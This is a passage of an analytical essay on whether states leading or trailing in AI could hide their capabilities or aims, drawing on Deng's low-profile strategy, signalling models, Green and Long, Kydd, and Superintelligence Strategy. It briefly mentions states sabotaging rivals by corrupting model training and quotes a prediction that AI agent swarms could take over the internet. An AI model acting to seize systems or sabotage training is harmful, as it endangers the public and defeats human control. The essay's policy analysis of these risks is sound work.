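The silence changed few minds because China would probably have gone quiet whether or not it had abandoned the plan. Suppose an American official thought it 80 per cent likely that China was still pursuing the plan. If China was certain to go quiet after abandoning it, and 90 per cent likely to go quiet under pressure while still pursuing it, then after the silence the official should still think it 78 per cent likely that China was pursuing the plan. These numbers are invented, but the estimate would change little whenever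 a sincere government and an insincere one would both go quiet. Cutting the subsidies would have been much better evidence, but it would also have meant giving up the plan.

A country can sometimes return to a low profile after its aims have been exposed, and China managed something like this after 1996. Its neighbours had seen the missiles and the structures on Mischief Reef, yet most of them were cooperating with it again within a few years. China's economy was then about a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, compared with about two-thirds by 2018. In the 1990s China also made sacrifices, such as holding its currency steady during the Asian financial crisis, while in 2018 it mostly changed its vocabulary. A government can resume restraint whenever it likes, by leaving reefs alone or shelving disputes. But it can't make its rivals forget what they have learned about its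 aims, and if it suddenly goes quiet, they may conclude that it is hiding something.

### How it looks since 2025

Recent scholarship tends to treat the change as finished. Friso Stevens writes in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) that striving for achievement has replaced Deng's dictum, and that Xi is using the wealth his three predecessors built to expand China's influence in East Asia. He thinks Xi wants China to regain primacy there by 2049, through military preparation and by wearing down weaker countries with propaganda, covert influence and legal claims.

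Stevens describes three leaders saving and a fourth spending, which resembles deferral. His description also follows the party's own story, in which China stood up under Mao, grew rich under Deng and is growing strong under Xi. That story flatters Xi and is not good evidence of what Deng or Jiang intended. Stevens puts most weight on domestic politics, arguing that the party's survival comes before everything else, so Chinese leaders confront the United States mainly for a domestic audience, even when this damages trade they need. He deliberately holds American policy constant, so his account doesn't show how much of Xi's conduct is a response to tariffs and alliances.

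China's handling of rare earths shows roughly how far it has moved from the low profile. Johnston had to search Japanese customs records to find out whether Beijing had restricted them at all in 2010. In April 2025 it announced export controls on seven of them, two days after Trump imposed sweeping new tariffs, and carmakers abroad ran short within weeks. In October it published much broader rules that also applied to manufacturing in other countries. At the end of that month Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed a truce, under which China suspended the October rules for a year in return for American concessions on tariffs and export controls.

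## What a state leading in AI could hide or forgo

Keeping a low profile required little of Deng's China because it had little strength to hide. A state that leads in artificial intelligence, as the United States does now, would have to hide its lead, which is harder and means giving up more. China, which is trying to catch up, is closer to its position under Deng, but it can no longer count on seeming too small to worry about.

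### The leader and the pursuer

American firms still dominated the frontier of AI in January 2026, while China competed with cheaper models, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). In April the analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He thought the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to build AI as capable as people mattered. Chinese developers look stronger on other measures. In March 2026 they had seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely used index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

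| | Deng's China, early 1990s | China in AI | United States in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Far behind | Second, and short of advanced chips | Ahead |
| What it might hide | How fast it would grow | Ways round American export controls | How far ahead it is |
| What waiting might bring | Wealth and foreign technology | Time to make its own chips | Better terms, if the lead widens |
| Who would have to keep quiet | Party leaders, diplomats, the army | Ministries, state laboratories, private firms | Private firms and their investors, as well as officials |

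Deferral makes sense for a state that is getting stronger. This applies to an AI leader only if it expects its lead to widen, for instance because its AI systems speed up the building of better ones. If it expects China to catch up, it is in the position of Fearon's established power and loses some of its advantage each year it waits.

Washington has found it hard to tell which case it is in. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an OpenAI executive, Katrina Mulligan, said her company had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the American ones, apparently at lower cost. The Hoover Institution (2026) calls this a strategic shock, because American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. But a country can be badly misjudged by a rival even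 when it has hidden nothing, and Beijing does not seem to have planned this surprise. A Carnegie Endowment study of July 2025 describes China's own leaders as seemingly surprised by DeepSeek's success.

The American government also doesn't build the most capable systems itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, concedes that private companies have the strongest motive and ability to build them. The government can still buy the companies' systems, and has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rivals may believe the government's ties to these companies are closer than they are. An American president who wanted a low profile in AI would therefore need the cooperation of several companies that compete with one another for customers and attention.

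### When a capability is worth hiding

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied the choice between hiding and revealing military capabilities. They focused on what they call clandestine capabilities, which depend on a weakness that the enemy could fix if it knew. For example, a method of breaking into the enemy's computers may stop working once the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. But a secret weapon doesn't deter anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine to destroy the world in retaliation for an attack, but the machine can't deter the Americans because they haven't been told about it.

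In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long said a state should be readier to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and the enemy would take a long time to fix the weakness that capability exploits. It should keep the capability secret if nothing else will do the job and the weakness is easy to fix.

His main example is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of major war that it could hardly get any other way. The Americans expected the Soviets to adapt easily if they found out, so they kept it secret until John Walker, a spy in the navy, gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home under protection. By the 1980s, the Americans had regained some of their ability to track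 the submarines. They had also come to think that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew, so admirals discussed tracking openly before Congress to persuade Moscow that it could not keep up.

By this reasoning, the expected loss from showing a capability is roughly *w* × *c* × *V*, where *w* is the chance of a war, *c* is the chance that the enemy counters the capability in time because it has seen it, and *V* is what the capability would be worth in that war. The owner should show it if the political gain, *G*, is larger than this loss. In an invented example, *G* is 0.5, *w* is 0.1 and *V* is 10. If the capability relies on a software flaw that the enemy would certainly repair, *c* is 1 and the expected loss is 1, so the owner should hide it. If the enemy has only a 20 per cent chance of finding a counter, the expected loss is 0.2, so the owner should show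 it. A second tool for the same job makes *V* smaller, so a unique capability is more worth hiding.

A lead in AI includes both kinds of capability. By this test, a list of unrepaired flaws that a model has found in a rival's software is worth hiding, because the rival could repair them if it saw the list. A general lead in AI is not worth hiding, because a rival that knows about it still needs years to acquire the chips, power and engineers to catch up.

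The sum assumes, however, that the owner gains by impressing its rival. A state that wants a low profile would rather not do so, which makes its *G* small and possibly negative. The United States wanted the Soviets to react to its stealth aircraft. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 as a successful use of disclosure, which can push a rival to waste money on the wrong weapons. A government alarmed by a rival's AI lead would probably spend the money on AI, and there is little reason to think it would be wasted.

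A middle course is to show what a weapon does and hide how it works. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how American intelligence fed Moscow misleading details about stealth in the 1980s while letting Moscow learn that the technology was real. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks China does something similar with its destroyers, which look as good as American ones, though outsiders can't tell whether they are. AI companies do much the same for commercial reasons when they publish test scores and sell access to a trained model but keep the model on their own computers. This protects their methods, but it is the opposite of keeping a low profile.

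### What gives a lead away

Satellites can photograph data centres, and a building that draws as much power as a city is hard to disguise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. A rival can use such figures to estimate roughly how much computing power a country has, but not to learn what the computers are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a major advance in algorithms could make an estimate based on computing power alone inaccurate. An American lead in algorithms would therefore be easier to hide than a lead in data centres.

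The need for revenue makes AI capabilities harder to hide. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* put planned American spending on AI data centres at over $1 trillion by 2030. Companies have to earn that back, which mostly means selling the use of their best models. Customers then learn roughly what the models can do, and they can include foreign governments, through an intermediary if necessary. Published test scores help to attract customers and investors, so companies have a reason to advertise capabilities that a discreet government would prefer to keep quiet. But the scores cover only the models that a company chooses to submit, and it may have a better one that it hasn't disclosed.

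A government could avoid the commercial problem by paying for a secret model for its own use, but it would lose the revenue and might get a worse tool. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may disappoint when it is needed. The same worry seems reasonable for an AI system that the public has never used, since users find faults that its makers did not think to look for. Secrecy can also keep officials from knowing what their own government has. Green and Long report that American war games sometimes ask players to trust in capabilities that nobody will describe to them, which one player called "magic pixie dust". An official negotiating with Beijing about AI might likewise have to rely on capabilities that nobody will describe.

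People are also a lasting weak point of any secret project, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would defeat its own purpose. Some people make mistakes, and others may leak because of their convictions, debts or fears. Ernest Herold, who worked on defence investment at NATO after a career in the army and at IBM, said on the same podcast as Long that the technology industry is not inclined to secrecy, and that some Silicon Valley companies had refused to work for the government at all. But he thought that companies that do take defence contracts learn the rules quickly.

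A rival with good spies may still not learn what it most needs to know. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China would probably have time to notice an acceleration in American AI research, but that following a technology through espionage is much easier than predicting its effects. Influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough could catch them unprepared even if nobody in Washington had tried to deceive them.

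### A secret machine and a modest founder

The clearest recent case of concealment comes from China, the state trying to catch up. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reports that Chinese engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype of the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Former ASML engineers worked on the copy under false names, with false identity cards, and met former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers, and keeps its teams apart so that each knows only its own part of the work.

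The secrecy fits Green and Long's two conditions well, because China has no other source of such machines and the United States could easily make the project harder. The builders depend on parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand and sometimes through intermediaries who hide the real buyer, and on export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. If Washington and its allies knew which parts mattered, they could try to cut off the supply.

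The project stayed secret for less than a year after the team finished the prototype in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters, and others added details. The evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and the Chinese authorities did not comment. The machine has produced the right kind of light but no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The leak therefore mainly revealed how fast China was progressing. The head of ASML had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", but after the leak it seemed that China might need fewer.

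Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had spoken in a very different tone that June. In a front-page interview with the *People's Daily*, he said that the United States overstated Huawei's achievements and that Huawei's best single chips were still a generation behind, as reported in Ma (2025), *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*. "Huawei is not that great," he said, in Fortune's (2025) translation. These were the first public remarks by him or his company on its advanced chipmaking, according to StratNews Global's *Huawei CEO Admits Firm's Chips Lag Behind US Counterparts*.

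Ren seems to have been telling the truth in the interview, though he had a motive to understate Huawei's strength, as *taoguang yanghui* would advise, because Washington was warning other countries against using the company's AI chips. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) notes that his remarks largely agreed with an earlier press report that the chips often overheated. He also explained that Huawei made up some of the difference by linking many chips together, which a company trying to hide its strength would be unlikely to volunteer.

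Ren was candid about how strong Huawei was but said nothing about how quickly China might catch up. The prototype in Shenzhen was already running, and one of the Reuters sources said that Ren himself briefs senior leaders on the chip effort. In the worked example of deferral, a rising power had a reason to hide how quickly it might catch up.

### Aims that both sides announced

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, openly declaring an ambition that a low-profile strategy would have hidden. Once the ambition was public, Beijing could not hide it again, as with "Made in China 2025". Recorded Future (2025), an American security firm, compared China and the United States on funding, talent, computing power and other measures, and thought China unlikely to gain a lasting lead by 2030.

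The American aim is just as public. In May 2025 Donald Trump said that a deal with the United Arab Emirates would secure American "dominance in AI". A president who later claimed to want only a modest share of the benefits would struggle to reconcile that with Trump's statement.

A published aim can still be ambiguous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had built and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts an American obsession with human-level AI to the several different races China is running, and The Economist found Chinese firms more interested in practical uses. China could have large ambitions for AI in its economy without seeking the lasting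 dominance that most worries Americans.

If either government wanted to conceal an aim, AI would make that easier. Doshi could base his argument about China's intentions on the weapons it bought, because an aircraft carrier and a sea mine suit different purposes. But the same data centre can train a model to write software for a bank or to plan an attack on one, and a rival cannot tell from the building which its owner intends. An AI leader may therefore find it hard to hide its strength but quite easy to hide what the strength is for, roughly as Liu Bei did in Cao Cao's garden.

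The five-year plan that China published in March 2026 could be a sign of new discretion about AI, but it is weak evidence of a hidden plan. Caixin's commentator found the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese developers. Planners would write in the same tone if they doubted AI's economic returns or worried about its effect on employment. The evidence is weaker still while Chinese companies are publicizing their models as much as they can.

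### Refusing to lead and putting off disputes

Deng refused to lead the developing countries because China was too weak and because it would lose the initiative. An AI leader can't claim weakness, but something like the second reason does apply to it, since it pays to find out what works and its pursuers can then copy it for less. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes part of China's low training costs to distillation, which trains one model on the output of another. A country might sensibly prefer to stay second if it can save money this way.

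To decline leadership in AI, the United States would have to stop short of building the most capable system it could, or give up its claim to set the rules that others follow. Stopping short would be a real sacrifice, but a single company that stopped might only hand the lead to another. The government would have to coordinate the companies, but it has said that it wants to dominate the field.

The Chinese government has not held back in the way Deng advised. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to download, and by March 2026 outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Kotasthane and his colleagues count geopolitical prestige and influence among five reasons for publishing models freely. The others are commercial as well as political,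 so not every free model is a bid for leadership. China's proposal for a world organisation for AI plainly is a bid for leadership. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) discusses the proposal in an account of that year's AI conference in Shanghai.

The disputes the two countries might put off are mostly about chips and rules. On chips, China is both complaining and waiting. Chinese participants told the Asia Society's visitors that export controls and the American blacklist of companies had replaced tariffs as their main grievance, and their main request was that Washington take firms off the list. Chinese laboratories have adapted to the chip shortage, though this has taken up some of their engineers' time. The work in Shenzhen also continues, and if it succeeds, China will no longer need the concession it is asking for.

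The leader is the one that might gain by delaying an agreement on rules. Suppose the United States and China could agree now on limits to military AI, enforced by inspections. If the United States expected its lead to widen, it would get better terms by waiting, and China would do better to settle at once. If the United States expected its lead to shrink, the reverse would hold. Whether it called for an early or late agreement would therefore depend on a forecast that it would have good reason to keep secret.

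A country that is behind in AI could also lose much more by waiting than Deng did. The disputed islands were still there after China had grown, even if other claimants had occupied some of the reefs. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, an early lead could help the leader pull further ahead, and by the time China had its own chips there might be much less left to bargain over. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but a government that thought it likely would have little reason to bide its time.

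### Deng's phrase in arguments about AI

Few writers seem to have applied the low-profile guidance directly to AI, for either country. The closest case for doing so came in February 2025 from Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen who advises Beijing. *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* (Cai, 2025), in The Korea Times, reports that he urged China to stay sober after DeepSeek because it still lagged far behind the United States, and quotes him as saying that "excessive nationalism" would hurt China in future competition. This sounds like Deng's advice not to boast, but Zheng also wanted China to make open-source AI a national policy, so he was asking it to boast less about its technology while still making that technology public.

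The Chinese scholar Huang Ping came closer to Deng's refusal of leadership. He argued in September 2025 that China should aim for approximate parity with the United States and keep pace in the most urgent areas, without trying to "crush" its opponent, according to *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* in Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary. This was again partly an argument from weakness, since he thought China was weaker at original invention and better at applying what others have invented.

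Chinese writers who look to the party's past for a guide to AI don't always choose Deng. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng borrowed Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside, which meant building strength where the enemy was weak before attacking its strongholds. Di thinks China's AI industry is more resilient than America's, which he sees as betting too much on superintelligence. Mao's slogan, like the Pentagon's translation of Deng's, implies that the waiting ends in capturing something.

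One argument for a low profile is that visible success seems to frighten people. The worldwide attention to DeepSeek cut the chipmaker Nvidia's value by 17 per cent in a day, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes American alarm deepening to near panic as one Chinese model followed another, and mentions reports that the Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models altogether. China might have caused less alarm if it had not released DeepSeek abroad.

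But the same Chinese account dates the campaign to restrict China's technology industries to Trump's first term, years before DeepSeek, so a low profile now would be unlikely to end it. China would also lose the foreign users its open models depend on. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption, which only works if people abroad know that the models exist and are good. China could hide its chipmaking machines and still advertise its models, which is more or less what it has done.

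### Withholding for safety and hiding for advantage

A developer may hold back a model because it is dangerous, but to outsiders this can look like an attempt to stay ahead. Two American companies held models back in 2026. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, but let METR, an American non-profit that measures AI systems, test an early version. METR reported in May that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released.

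Both companies showed what their models could do but withheld the means, as the Pentagon did with stealth. OpenAI's manuscripts alone don't show whether it was holding its model back because of the model's risks, cost or value to the company.

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write its own software and train the next model, and a government might have access as well. Withholding a model for safety may therefore widen the company's lead, even if the motive is sincere. To forgo the advantage, the company would also have to limit its own use, which is harder for outsiders to check.

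A restriction meant for safety should loosen once the danger has passed, for instance when software makers have fixed the flaws the model can find, while one meant to preserve an advantage should loosen once rivals have caught up. In practice both could happen at about the same time, because a restriction also becomes pointless as a safety measure once a rival has an equal model.

A developer whose AI model finds flaws in widely used software can report them to the software's maintainers, or a government can secretly collect them for use against an enemy. On Green and Long's reasoning, a flaw that nobody else knows about and that anyone could repair is the kind of secret a state should guard most closely. Reporting it destroys its value as a weapon against both friends and rivals.

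## How rivals would read an AI leader's restraint

A company that withholds a model for safety looks much like one that withholds it for advantage, and rivals would have the same trouble interpreting the restraint of a state that leads in AI. A state that means to dominate its rivals later has good reason to keep quiet until it can, but one that means them no harm will probably keep quiet too. Chinese officials should recognise the problem, since the Pentagon spent years interpreting China's low profile through the phrase "hide our capacities and bide our time".

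### How little a low profile proves

Call an AI leader hostile if it would use a decisive lead to dominate other countries, and benign if it wouldn't. Suppose a rival government thinks the two equally likely. Nearly all leaders of both kinds would keep a low profile, say 90 per cent of the hostile ones and 95 per cent of the benign ones. After the rival has watched the leader keep quiet, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the leader is hostile:

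0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

The leader's silence has changed the rival's estimate that it is hostile by about one percentage point, for the same reason that the Americans learned so little from Beijing's silence about "Made in China 2025". If the leader lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, which 80 per cent of benign leaders but only 20 per cent of hostile ones would do, the estimate falls to 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative.

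The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was to begin with:

| Rival's initial belief that the leader is hostile | After a low profile | After accepting inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 49% | 20% |
| 80% | 79% | 50% |

Whether 49 per cent is low enough depends on what the rival stands to lose. If it would lose 10 by being dominated by a hostile leader and 3 by starting a preventive war now, it does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of domination above 30 per cent. In the middle row, then, inspection would prevent a war but a low profile wouldn't. But the rival may doubt that AI can give anyone that kind of dominance. If it thinks the chance of that is only 50 per cent, it attacks only when it is more than 60 per cent sure that the leader is hostile, and the low profile is enough. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, relies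 heavily on this sort of doubt. It argues that a rival certain of both American dominance and American hostility would be very hard to reassure, and that an unsure one would be much easier.

The estimate for inspection is the weak point in the example. If a hostile leader could show inspectors one data centre and train its best models in another, perhaps 70 per cent of hostile leaders would agree to inspection, and the rival's estimate that the leader is hostile would fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. Benign leaders might also refuse, because inspectors could take commercial secrets. If only 30 per cent of benign leaders and 20 per cent of hostile ones accepted, acceptance would lower the estimate to 40 per cent and refusal would raise it only to 53 per cent.

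### Signals that a hostile state would not send

The standard account of how a state can reassure another that distrusts it comes from *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book, both by the American political scientist Andrew Kydd. In his model, neither side knows whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it. Each can start with a gesture on something of limited importance before the larger stakes come up. The gesture reassures only if a state that meant to exploit the other would be unwilling to make it, so it has to be big enough to put off such a state but small enough that a well-meaning one will risk it while still unsure of the other side.

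Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles while the United States scrapped 846, and it let American inspectors onto its territory. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Even so, Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Most remaining doubters were convinced only after Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

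A signal can require a large sacrifice and still not show that the leader is benign. As above, each side loses 3 in a war, and domination is worth 10 to a hostile leader. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of attacking a leader that offers no reassurance, and never attacks one that does. If they offer no reassurance, a benign leader expects to lose 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and a hostile one expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = 7.4.

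If reassurance means spending money on a gesture, the benign leader will spend up to 0.6. The hostile leader will spend up to 2.6, because avoiding an attack raises its expected gain from 7.4 to 10, so it can match anything the benign leader is willing to spend. If reassurance means giving up the tools of domination and losing 0.5 in business, the benign leader agrees, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. The hostile leader refuses, because agreeing would turn its expected gain of 7.4 into a loss of 0.5. If the rival were certain to attack anyone who refused, the hostile leader would agree too, but it would no longer have the means to do harm.

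Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about money with a formal model. An aggressive state on its way to a decisive advantage has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, so it will match any payment the restrained state would make, "feign restraint, and bide its time". They are somewhat more hopeful about penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its word. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, both kinds of state will make the promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

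A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments could do little to punish a state that had outgrown them. A sum of money that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

Patell and Guest point out that signalling models usually assume a state's aims stay the same, whereas a new president may have different ones, and the same president may want more once more is within reach. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the next American president abandoned the deal less than three years later. Chinese officials would presumably remember this if the United States made them a promise about superintelligence.

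### How people take an enemy's concessions

Kydd's states draw the correct conclusion from a signal, but people often don't. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some people that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, others that it came from a group of policy analysts, and others that it came from Gorbachev. Among those told it was Reagan's, 90 per cent considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent for the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

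Part of this drop is reasonable, since people have reason to suspect that a plan their enemy proposes will benefit him. But the plan was the same in every case, and 46 points is a large drop to result from changing the name attached to it.

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested costly signals more directly in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections as well as limits. If people reasoned as in the table above, the most suspicious should have changed their views most, because inspection moves the bottom row by 30 points and the top row by only 14. Instead, the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signal divided Americans further.

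Other experiments are more encouraging. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the prospect of punishment for a broken promise can make assurances credible. They also cite a 2021 study by Cebul and colleagues to support the view that a reputation for restraint helps. All this evidence is limited because members of the public answering a survey have less information than a government with an intelligence service, and less reason to get the answer right. But Scowcroft, who had good information and strong reason to judge Gorbachev correctly, still doubted him for months.

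An AI leader would thus have the most trouble convincing hardliners in a rival capital who would argue for sabotage or war, though they are the people it most needs to convince. A concession might still help by strengthening the hardliners' opponents. In *The Price of Peace*, the less distrustful people shifted their views, and in a government such people often need an argument to use against the hardliners.

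### Whether a rival would strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that any state that visibly reaches for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect rivals to disable its project. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, attack cooling systems or power plants with software, and as a last resort bomb the data centres, though the paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and describes it as the default because it needs no treaty.

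They don't think a leader could escape by hiding its project underground. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They also reject a voluntary pause, since armies want the capabilities a pause would forbid and nobody could check that the other side had stopped.

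If an AI leader keeps a low profile, a rival that can see a huge data centre but not what runs in it might sabotage one that merely answers customers' questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain openness, including inspections. They suggest that an AI system could one day examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was building a dangerous model, so the owner would not have to show secrets to foreign inspectors. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over and photograph their territory.

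The threat of sabotage bothers some readers more than the secrecy does. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply in a newsletter on the geopolitics of advanced AI, credits the three with starting a necessary debate but objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce controls. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a war is likely. They looked at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and worked through three scenarios in which one state might attack another over it. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. RAND, an American research organisation, published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks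 of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its framework turns on four variables:

- what kind of shift in power the attacker expects
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether the attacker thinks that conflict with this rival is coming anyway.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly predict hacking and covert sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war. A rival could be likely to corrupt a training run even if it is very unlikely to fire a missile. Physical attacks do happen. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but those two countries have no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

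Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader may therefore be the country most tempted to strike once it has a monopoly to protect. A rival would want to know whether the leader was building superintelligence, and also whether it would attack the rival's data centres. The rival could not learn the second from the usual signs of a low profile, such as modest speeches and unreleased models.

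According to the RAND study, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that this implies advisers who convince politicians that AI is immensely powerful may be making war more likely, while those who say little may be making it less likely. He doesn't conclude that advisers should keep quiet, but the RAND finding is the best argument for a low profile in this literature, because a government that talks constantly about dominance and superintelligence leads its rivals to believe in both.

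The two camps disagree about protecting data centres. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites because they make an attack less worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reach understandings not to harden them, and compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They think even a rumour of fortification could persuade a rival that a bid for monopoly was under way. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, as part of a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Resilience seems the better choice if the main danger is a sudden attack rather than a rival's suspicion. A leader that hardened its data centres but opened them to inspection might gain the protection while causing less alarm, although the inspectors would learn where the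 weak points were.

### Reactions in 2026

The nearest thing to an offer of restraint from the leading side came from a company, Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

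Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the part about China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China disguised as concern for safety. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI and served no one's interest. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, had published his own essay that Sunday, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. He may well have written it before seeing Amodei's, in which case it would be a sign of what Chinese officials already expected from Americans.

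The Chinese reading was self-serving, with a summit between Xi and Trump less than two weeks away, but it was not foolish. A leader that slows down while keeping chips from the country behind it gives up very little of its lead. Most hostile leaders would gladly make this offer. Most benign ones might too if they thought, as Amodei does, that slowing down without the chip controls would let a dangerous rival overtake them. So the essay should not have changed a careful Chinese reader's view much in either direction.

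One part of the proposal did require Anthropic to give something up. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did. This resembles inspection, but it would do little to reassure Beijing unless Beijing had some say in choosing the evaluators. Beijing may also overestimate Washington's ties to Anthropic. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

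Within three days, a Chinese state newspaper and Donald Trump had interpreted the same campaign in opposite ways. The newspaper saw a plan to hold China back, while Trump dismissed the push for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" and warned that China might overtake the United States because of it.

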